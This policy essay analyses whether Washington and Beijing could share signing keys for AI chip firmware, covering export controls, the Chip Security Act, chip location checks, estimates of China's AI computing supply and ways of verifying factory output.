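The summons came two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales and days after trade talks in Stockholm (Chen 2025, *For Nvidia*), so Beijing may have wanted bargaining leverage. But a large number of H20s were about to arrive and the White House had just endorsed location checks, so Beijing may also have had real security concerns.

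Beijing is probably not acting only to help Chinese manufacturers, because officials are accepting such harm to Chinese AI developers, who say they prefer Nvidia chips and cannot get enough domestic ones. Security is probably not the only aim either, since it would have given officials little reason to question Alibaba and ByteDance. The motives are hard to separate because replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones serves all of them. American officials have strengthened the link between these motives. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of H20 sales as a way to curb Huawei's growth in China, scepticism about the chip there rose sharply, according to Geopolitechs, and ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips* reported that Chinese analysts were calling the sales a trap to prolong dependence. A chip with a shared key therefore has to look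 better to Beijing than a Huawei chip, which is harder than improving on Nvidia's assurances.

### What half of the signing authority would give Beijing

If joint signing applied to Nvidia accelerators in China, it would protect Beijing most against hostile updates, because Beijing could refuse to sign them. Beijing could also refuse to sign firmware that added location reporting or a new licence check.

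Joint signing would protect against only some of Yuyuantiantan's examples. It would block altered start-up firmware, which would need China's signature, but only if Chinese engineers had also reviewed the version installed at the factory. The CUDA route would stay open unless the governments extended joint signing to software on the host computer. A timer hidden in the power circuits needs no firmware, so joint signing would not stop it. China's half of the key also could not rule out tampering in transit. Trump requires H200s for China to travel from Taiwan through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff. That detour invites suspicion of tampering, which only an inspection of the hardware could settle.

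For China's signature to mean much, its reviewers would also need the source code and a way to confirm that the finished file was built from it. Otherwise, they would be certifying American firmware that Beijing did not understand. With this access, they could look for code that collects data and refuse to sign it. Circular No. 317 set similar requirements for suppliers, but foreign trade groups fought the rules until Beijing suspended them.

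Holding half of the key would give Beijing almost no protection against losing supply. A veto cannot make Washington approve a sale or make Nvidia write a security fix. If the firmware expired, sharing the key would add a danger, because the United States could withhold its signature. Withholding it is the kind of supply-chain risk that the bank regulators defined. Beijing could reasonably insist on firmware that never expires or on a permissive baseline.

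Sharing the key would not help China's industrial policy and might hurt it. If joint signing made Nvidia's chips safe enough for state data centres, Huawei would lose one of the best arguments for buying its products. If the agreement also covered Huawei's Ascend chips, Washington would gain a veto over firmware that China now controls alone. One stated aim of the 2014 bank policy was to avoid depending on outsiders for core technologies, so accepting an American signature on Ascend firmware would reverse a policy more than a decade old.

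The strongest argument that Beijing could accept a joint scheme starts with the chips China already has. Smuggled Nvidia accelerators supply about 22 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Legally imported chips add to that, and Nvidia alone signs the firmware on all of them. If the two governments could bring these chips into a joint scheme, Beijing would gain a veto over firmware in which it now has no formal say, without giving up control of anything made in China. The bank rules left room for foreign technology whose maker opened it to inspection, and the *People's Daily* commentator asked for proof. Access to source code and a Chinese signature would go some way towards providing it.

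Chinese officials have also claimed an interest in rules of this kind. In October 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson defended proposed export controls on Chinese AI as a way to ensure the technology's "safety and controllability", keep AI under human control and promote international AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The spokesperson was speaking generally about China's own technology and did not mention hardware. None of the Chinese officials, scholars and commentators in the H20 dispute discussed shared custody either, so their statements show what they reject in chips under sole American control but not what they would accept instead.

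The veto is worth less than it first appears because Chinese operators can already decline updates they distrust. Joint signing would add inspection and protect operators who install updates without checking them. An agreement that made updates compulsory would take away the freedom to decline them, and Beijing would have to decide whether its veto made up for that.

Beijing would also have to trust the offer. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst in Washington, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers could start to catch up with domestic demand in 2027. If he is right, an agreement that covered only Nvidia's chips would become less valuable to Beijing with each year of negotiation.

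## Would Washington let Beijing hold signing power over American chips?

An offer to share signing power would have to come from Washington, whose policy on AI chips assumes that the United States alone decides which chips China may have. American officials and legislators often argue about chip sales, smuggling and tracking, but rarely if ever about shared keys. Their likely answer therefore has to be inferred partly from their positions on those other questions. Nearly all of those positions suggest they would refuse.

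### What Washington uses chip controls for

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell an advanced AI chip to China. Applicants get no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Commerce can allow or block sales without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer. The main stated purpose of these controls is military. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to be sure that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

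President Trump took a more commercial approach in December 2025, when he allowed H200 sales to China in return for a 25 per cent payment. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, had already told Transformer in 2025 that the White House was giving more weight to American chip firms' market share (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

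Congress tried to take back some of the decision. Early in 2026 Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of the strongest chips to countries of concern, require licences for a weaker tier, and let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. Mast compared this to the rules for arms sales. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred to ban H200 sales outright. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, thought the bill would make Congress a regulator and that it would do the job badly.

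On 16 November 2026 BIS extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A chip now needs a licence if it is going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data centre that takes on such customers later needs permission then, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU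 Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with American headquarters.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for coordination to keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no mechanism. The two leaders hugged and praised each other but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

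Sacks and Mast disagree about how much to sell and whether the president or Congress should decide, but neither has suggested that a foreign government should share the decision. If the firmware needed a Chinese signature, Washington could no longer change what an exported chip does without the consent of the country it is trying to restrain. A joint signing body would also look much like the global regulation that Trump rejected in Shenzhen.

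### What the Chip Security Act would require

A proposal in Congress for controls on individual chips would leave all the authority with the United States. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven colleagues from both parties, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters presented it as a way to compete with China. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group, placed the United States in "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and ZDNet Korea (2026) thought the case had been decisive.

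In June, Huizenga offered a later text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. After that, every data-centre AI chip sent abroad, or moved within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to China or another destination of concern.

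Commerce could accept periodic audits of the buyer's site, electronic location checks answered by the chips, or an American company's certification that none of the chips under its continuous control is missing. It could also approve other methods that worked equally well. A supplier could therefore comply without a tracker if Commerce accepted audits or certificates. The Congressional Budget Office reads the bill this way too, although news reports tend to describe it as a tracking mandate. The office expects BIS to need ten more employees and about $12 million up to 2031 for the work.

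Location checks would use the attestation keys already in Nvidia's GPUs. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives *t* seconds after the message was sent must come from within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip whose reply arrives after 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip can be made to seem farther away but not nearer. The check doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or what it is computing. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, and that Nvidia could introduce it in as little as six months.

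The Chip Security Act has gaps that matter for a treaty. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), an essay by a blogger who claims no legal training, points out that periodic audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest buyer could move chips before the inspectors came. The committee's version also lets Commerce record the location and user of every exported chip but does not require it to. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international agreement.

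Chipmakers have fought the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet asked the committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a study of whether they would work. In March 2026 the semiconductor association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site summarising a report in MIT Technology Review. But Foster told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical talks that of course they could do the tracking, though they never put it in writing.

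Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster is promoting his own bill. But the company's products make his account plausible. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips are in. According to The Standard, Nvidia said at the end of November 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology.

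Huizenga's text seems not to have reached the House floor in the summer. The amendment listed under his name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns technology transfers to Australia and Britain, and the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. A scandal at Nvidia then revived the proposal. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, days after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed. The Singapore company is under investigation over suspected chip smuggling to China, and says it obeys export law. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to bring him back.

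By the start of December, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both wanted chip restrictions in the final defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. The Chip Security Act was still only a candidate for inclusion. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military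 spending.

If passed, the Act would help Washington locate chips but not disable them. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, a limit on where a chip will work, though it does not forbid them either. According to Infobae, Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. This is close to the operating licence that CNAS described in 2024, and an American agency would presumably issue it. If Congress passed such a law before any talks with China, sharing signing power would require Washington to give up part of an enforcement key it already held.

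### Patches, secrets and American users

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Nvidia's firmware that lets one cloud customer read another's data. Today Nvidia writes, signs and publishes the fix itself. With joint signing, the fix would also need Beijing's signature, and Chinese reviewers would learn about the flaw before most owners could repair it. Beijing could exploit the flaw in the meantime, or withhold its signature until it got something in return.

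The House has adopted, by voice vote, an amendment that would penalize that kind of disclosure. The amendment, from Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, would stop the Defense Department from contracting with providers that give entities in countries of concern advance notice of security vulnerabilities. The House Republican Cloakroom lists it among the changes to the defence bill. If the final law includes this clause, Nvidia could lose its Pentagon contracts for sending its patches to Beijing for approval.

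The flexHEG design offers a partial answer because its guarantee processor has its own firmware. The two governments could co-sign that firmware and let Nvidia patch the rest of the chip on its own, but Beijing would then have no veto over most of the code it worries about. An emergency procedure that let Nvidia's patches run at once and Beijing review them afterwards would have a similar weakness, because a hostile update could be presented as an urgent fix.

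Mast's complaint about "Chinese espionage, theft, and diversion" would apply even more strongly to source code. Chinese reviewers would need to read the code, and they might find flaws that Chinese intelligence could exploit or methods that Huawei could copy. Signing would not expose any code, because Beijing would sign only a hash. Publishing the guarantee processor's code would reduce the risk from review, since reviewers would learn nothing that was not already public.

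Damage to American users is the hardest objection to answer if the scheme covers all chips. If the firmware expires, Beijing could stop American military systems and cloud services by declining to sign, and Washington would have agreed in advance to give it that power. The Chip Security Act avoids this problem by exempting chips inside the United States from all its requirements. It also lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by buyer.

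A joint scheme could copy this by covering only chips sold to China. Nvidia could fuse a Chinese public key into those chips at the factory, while all others would require only Nvidia's signature. The company has already made a chip for one market, the H20. A Chinese veto could then delay patches and stop machines only in China, which makes this version the easiest to defend in Congress.

It would also appeal least to Beijing, because it would limit China's computers while leaving American training clusters unrestricted, and would renew Yuyuantiantan's complaint about chips made only for China. There would be little to sign anyway, because Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres is near zero.

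### Leverage and the law

Export controls let Washington change policy quickly and on its own. BIS even maintains that its October 2023 rules already prohibited renting out restricted chips to Chinese companies, although they contained no express ban. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) mocked this as a surprise that had supposedly been in the rules all along. Under joint signing, Washington would need Beijing's consent for some changes, such as adding location checks to chips already in China. Sacks objected to letting Congress limit the president's discretion over chip exports, so he would presumably object more strongly to letting Xi limit it.

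Washington would lose less leverage than it seems, because a veto over firmware gives Beijing no right to buy chips. Commerce could still refuse licences, and the November rule would work as before, but Washington would lose the ability to alter chips through Nvidia after they are sold.

Some legislators also see chip controls as something they could loosen in exchange for better security. The 2025 version of the bill, on the House Select Committee on China website, suggested that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partners. Huizenga's June text calls for similar recommendations from Commerce. Joint signing would offer a similar bargain to a rival, a possibility neither text discusses.

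The law is also an obstacle, though a weaker one than one might expect. The November rule covers software and technology associated with advanced chips as well as the hardware, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nvidia would therefore probably need a licence before it could show its firmware's source code to Chinese reviewers. But BIS could grant one, and an administration willing to approve 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers could approve a code review if it wanted the agreement badly enough.

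Congress may soon narrow that discretion. The updated AI Overwatch Act, which could also be added to the defence bill, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, so a China-only scheme would have no new frontier chips to govern. The bill's backers include Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Meeks and Warren have pressed for tighter controls. Giving Commerce the American key would also be contentious. Even some Trump officials have accused it of lax enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*.

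### What the leader could gain

One reason for Washington to share signing power is that export controls slow China down but don't let Washington see what Chinese laboratories are doing with the chips they have, or give it a say over Huawei's chips. An agreement that covered Chinese accelerators could do both. The United States also has a reason to settle the rules early, while it is ahead and China still wants its products.

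Whether the United States gains from shared control depends on what the rules limit. Suppose it has five times as much computing power as China. If both governments agree to stop adding chips, the United States keeps its fivefold advantage. If they instead cap training runs at a size China can reach, China can train a model as large as the largest American one. The United States could still use its extra chips to serve more customers and run more experiments, but not to train anything bigger. Most proposals for governance keys concern training runs, so under them the United States would give up part of its lead.

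That is a bad deal for Mast and FDD Action, who describe AI as an arms race to be won. It makes more sense to someone who thinks unrestricted training is dangerous whichever country does it, and who would therefore accept a limit at home to get one on China. Trump moved slightly towards this view in Shenzhen, where he said superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes, but he did not offer to limit American developers.

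Beijing has little reason to accept an American signature on Huawei's firmware unless it gets a comparable say over chips in the United States. The safest version of the scheme, covering only American chips sold to China, would protect American users but give Washington no control over the accelerators that China makes for itself.

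## How much of China's AI chip supply would the keys reach?

Legal purchases from American companies supplied very little of the computing power that China gained in 2026. About half came from Chinese factories, and most of the rest came from smugglers or from foreign data centres that rent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. A key built only into chips sold legally to China would reach almost none of this supply, while a key in every American chip might reach half of it. Washington and Beijing would have to agree to include Huawei's chips to cover the rest.

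Analysts compare AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, usually measured in 8-bit calculations per second. The unit ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate how well Chinese chips perform. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although its rated speed is closer to 80 per cent of the H100's.

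### Where the new computing power comes from

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, because the newest model, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100. Huawei's largest domestic rival, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though JP Morgan's analysts expected 300,000 to 350,000, according to 3DTested. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design accelerators. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic computing power at about 80 per cent, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

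The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the earlier smuggling estimate, has published a much lower figure for Huawei, which the Hudson Institute cites as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, so the range is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

Legal imports could have been the largest source. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that Washington's January rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected from Chinese factories. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has better memory. But Beijing held purchases back, reportedly requiring some buyers to take domestic chips too, in a 70:30 ratio. When Nvidia began shipping small batches, they brought in less than 1 per cent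 of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on Huawei. One per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's quarterly output would be under 60,000 H100-equivalents, so 50,000 is a reasonable guess for the year's legal imports. That could change quickly, because many H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

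Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and scales up the total for undetected cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion has come to light. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the volume each one sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000 over the same two years.

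Neither estimate covers 2026. The Institute for Progress puts China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and attributes about a fifth of it, roughly 920,000, to smuggled chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 from the smuggled share leaves an increase of only about 250,000 in 2026. The subtraction is crude because the two groups use different methods, but a fall in smuggling is plausible after the Supermicro arrests. A working figure of 400,000 for 2026 lies between this increase and the 2025 total.

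Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips that never enter China. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the total rented. The upper figure is roughly everything on the world rental market, and she thinks the true number is probably near the bottom. By November, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of its computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, the latter being about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. None of these estimates shows how much of the rented capacity was new in 2026. The table assumes half a million H100-equivalents.

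| Source of new computing power, 2026 | Working figure (H100-equivalents) | How far it could be off |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories | 1.1 million | About 350,000 on the Institute for Progress's lower estimate; about 1.75 million at the top of Epoch AI's range |
| Legal imports | 50,000 | Up to 1 million if Beijing had admitted the H200s |
| Smuggled chips | 400,000 | 190,000 to 1.3 million, Epoch AI's range for 2025 |
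| Foreign chips rented abroad | 500,000 | An assumption; the total rented is itself uncertain |
| Total | 2.05 million | |

### What holds Chinese factories back

A foundry makes many processors at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts it into pieces called dies. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced printing machines, so it has to draw fine features in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and wastes more silicon. Even so, wafer supply is probably not Huawei's main constraint. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected Huawei to need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies.

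Many of those dies don't work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies is roughly *e^(−DA)*, where *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of small phone processors, each 137 square millimetres, work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The low yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18 per cent to 35, though it leaves less silicon in each chip. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, against about three at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

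The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in America, make nearly all of it, and Washington has banned its sale to China since the end of 2024. China's main producer, CXMT, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026. CXMT has started making HBM3, which South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

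Huawei has filled the gap with foreign stockpiles and a workaround chip, the Ascend 950PR. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months before the ban, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026. Huawei also obtained TSMC wafers through another company, and SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies in its stockpile, according to The Decoder. The 950PR probably uses slower memory, similar to that in phones, and accounts for half of Huawei's 2026 units. Chips that rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory still supply about 380,000 of the year's 880,000 H100-equivalents. The other 500,000 or so are closer to what China can sustain by itself.

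### 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese HBM, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese producers, but that lead should shrink to 11 times by 2028. Nvidia's chips will by then have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times, so Huawei's weaker processors will become its main handicap. In the extreme case that Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply, Epoch AI estimates that it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents.

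Other forecasters assume that Huawei will make more chips and still find a wide gap. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2 per cent in the second, because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, claims that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China but agrees that supply is short. He does not expect global supply to meet demand before 2029, and thinks China may take longer, according to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*. He also said that the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, would enter mass production at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate includes 320,000 of them in 2026, so it may be too high by up to 160,000 H100-equivalents.

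The sharper disagreement concerns foreign chips. In October the Institute for Progress forecast that China's total would nearly double to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with American designs supplying about 65 per cent. The remaining 35 per cent is about 3 million H100-equivalents of Chinese design, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's low estimate for Huawei. Rented capacity alone would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million. In November Washington began requiring licences for large overseas rentals. According to ChinaTalk, the rule could sharply constrain China's supply, but only if the Commerce Department enforces it, and it does not currently cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States.

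### Three schemes and their coverage

Coverage is the share of new computing power that answers to the shared keys:

*coverage = G / A*

Here *G* is the governed computing power that a country adds in a year, and *A* is all the computing power it adds. The result should be calculated separately for each country, because a combined figure can be high even when most of one country's new computing power is ungoverned. For China in 2026, *A* is 2.05 million H100-equivalents.

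According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If 72 per cent of Nvidia's estimated 23 million H100-equivalents stays in the United States in 2026, the country will add about 17 million. The true number is higher because this estimate leaves out Google's own processors, which added 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide in the third quarter alone.

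If only American chips sold to China had keys, *G* would be the 50,000 legal imports, and the keys would cover about 2 per cent of China's supply. Smuggled and rented chips would not have keys because they were built for other markets. If Beijing had admitted a million H200s, coverage would have been about a third. Beijing could therefore raise or lower coverage by approving or blocking imports.

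Putting keys in all American chips would also cover the smuggled and rented ones, raising *G* to 950,000 and coverage of China's supply to 46 per cent. This assumes that the keys still work on smuggled chips. A chip that needs a licence to operate would be controlled anywhere, but one that only reports on itself could be hidden in a data centre where requests for reports never reach it. If the keys do not work on smuggled chips, coverage falls to 27 per cent.

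Keys in both countries' chips would in principle reach all of China's AI chip supply, but the actual share would depend on how many of Huawei's Ascend chips left the factory without them.

| Scheme | Coverage of China's new computing power | Coverage of America's | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only in American chips sold to China | 2% | 0% | Chinese buyers of legal imports, and almost nobody else |
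| Keys in all American chips | 46%, or 27% if smuggled chips escape | 100% | Mostly American companies, which own about 95% of the two countries' governed computing power |
| Keys in both countries' chips | 100%, or 80% if smuggled chips escape | 100% | Both countries, in proportion to what they build |

The middle scheme is the most lopsided. It covers 94 per cent of the computing power that the two countries add between them, including everything the United States adds but none of China's domestic chips. If a deadlock locked the chips, the United States would lose everything it had added under the scheme, while China would still have 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year. Washington and Beijing would also hold the keys to Nvidia chips bought by other countries.

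The 46 per cent figure is uncertain. It would be about 73 per cent with the Institute for Progress's low estimate for Huawei, and about 35 per cent with the top of Epoch AI's range. Enforcing export controls successfully would also lower it, because Washington could not govern China through American chips that China doesn't get. If smuggling and new rentals both fell by half, China would gain less computing power, but the keys would reach only 31 per cent of what it gained.

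### What would put the keys into Ascend chips?

Huawei promotes its chips as independent of foreign suppliers. Xu concedes that Chinese accelerators are slower than imported ones but says their supply is guaranteed. Xu adds that people in China do not accept a future in which outsiders decide which products the country may have. Requiring an American signature on Ascend firmware would take away the advantage of independence, which the localisation policy described earlier also favours.

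Beijing's best reason to agree would be how much it got in return. China would submit about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own production a year and receive a signature over at least 17 million in the United States. The terms would still have to remove the fear of a shutdown, probably by combining a permissive baseline with a shared signature that covered only the guarantee processor.

Washington could improve the offer by allowing sales of foreign HBM, on condition that every stack went into a jointly keyed Ascend. Huawei needs HBM more than anything else, and American controls are one reason it can't buy it. Beijing would get more chips, and Washington would get keys in chips that Huawei might otherwise have built with smuggled memory. Congress would probably object that the deal would speed up the company the controls are meant to slow. The offer would also lose its value once CXMT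 could supply Huawei with good enough memory.

### What Washington would need to see

A signed Ascend chip proves only that that particular chip carries the keys. Washington would also need evidence that Huawei was not making chips without the keys, and the obvious way to get it is to compare the materials entering the factories with the chips coming out.

Counting wafers would be a poor way to check how many AI chips China makes. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size. At a yield of 35 per cent, that gives about 50 good dies, enough for about 25 chips. The 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would need about 3,600 wafers a month, only 6 per cent of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC, so SMIC could hide a secret batch among wafers for phone processors. Inspectors would also have to know the yield. If SMIC declared 35 per cent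 and actually reached 40, Huawei could make one unrecorded chip for every seven it declared, and the number of wafers used would still match the declared output.

HBM is easier to watch because only CXMT and the smaller XMC make it in China in any quantity, and each 950DT with the smaller memory option uses four stacks. But counting HBM would miss the 950PR entirely, and counting it at Chinese factories would also miss smuggled stacks.

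The best place to count the chips is probably the packaging line, where a factory joins the processor dies to their memory. Every accelerator passes through that step, whatever memory it uses. Inspectors there could check that each package contained a guarantee processor, record its serial number and compare the total with the number of chips that later reported from data centres. They would need access to every packaging line, including ones Washington doesn't know about. Tom's Hardware reports that the ownership of two new plants dedicated to Huawei's chips is unclear. Because Huawei previously bought TSMC wafers through an intermediary, American officials would be slow to trust a list of factories.

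Satellite images allow a partial outside check on China's declarations. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. An analyst can compare such figures with the number of chips China has declared. A large site with too few declared chips would justify an inspection, though smaller amounts of undeclared computing power could go unnoticed in ordinary data centres.

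If Washington asked to inspect chip factories in China, Beijing would presumably ask for the same access to the factories that make American chips. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's dies in Taiwan, so equal treatment would put Chinese government inspectors inside Taiwanese factories. Washington could not grant that alone, and Taipei would have strong reasons to refuse. Beijing might instead accept a count of chips entering American data centres, but Washington would then find it hard to insist on factory inspections in China.

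### Does partial coverage still matter?

Even without a deal covering Huawei's Ascend chips, keys in all American chips would arguably govern much of the computing power China uses for frontier training, though less than half of its total. The leading Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia for their flagship models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2,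 the largest in the world.

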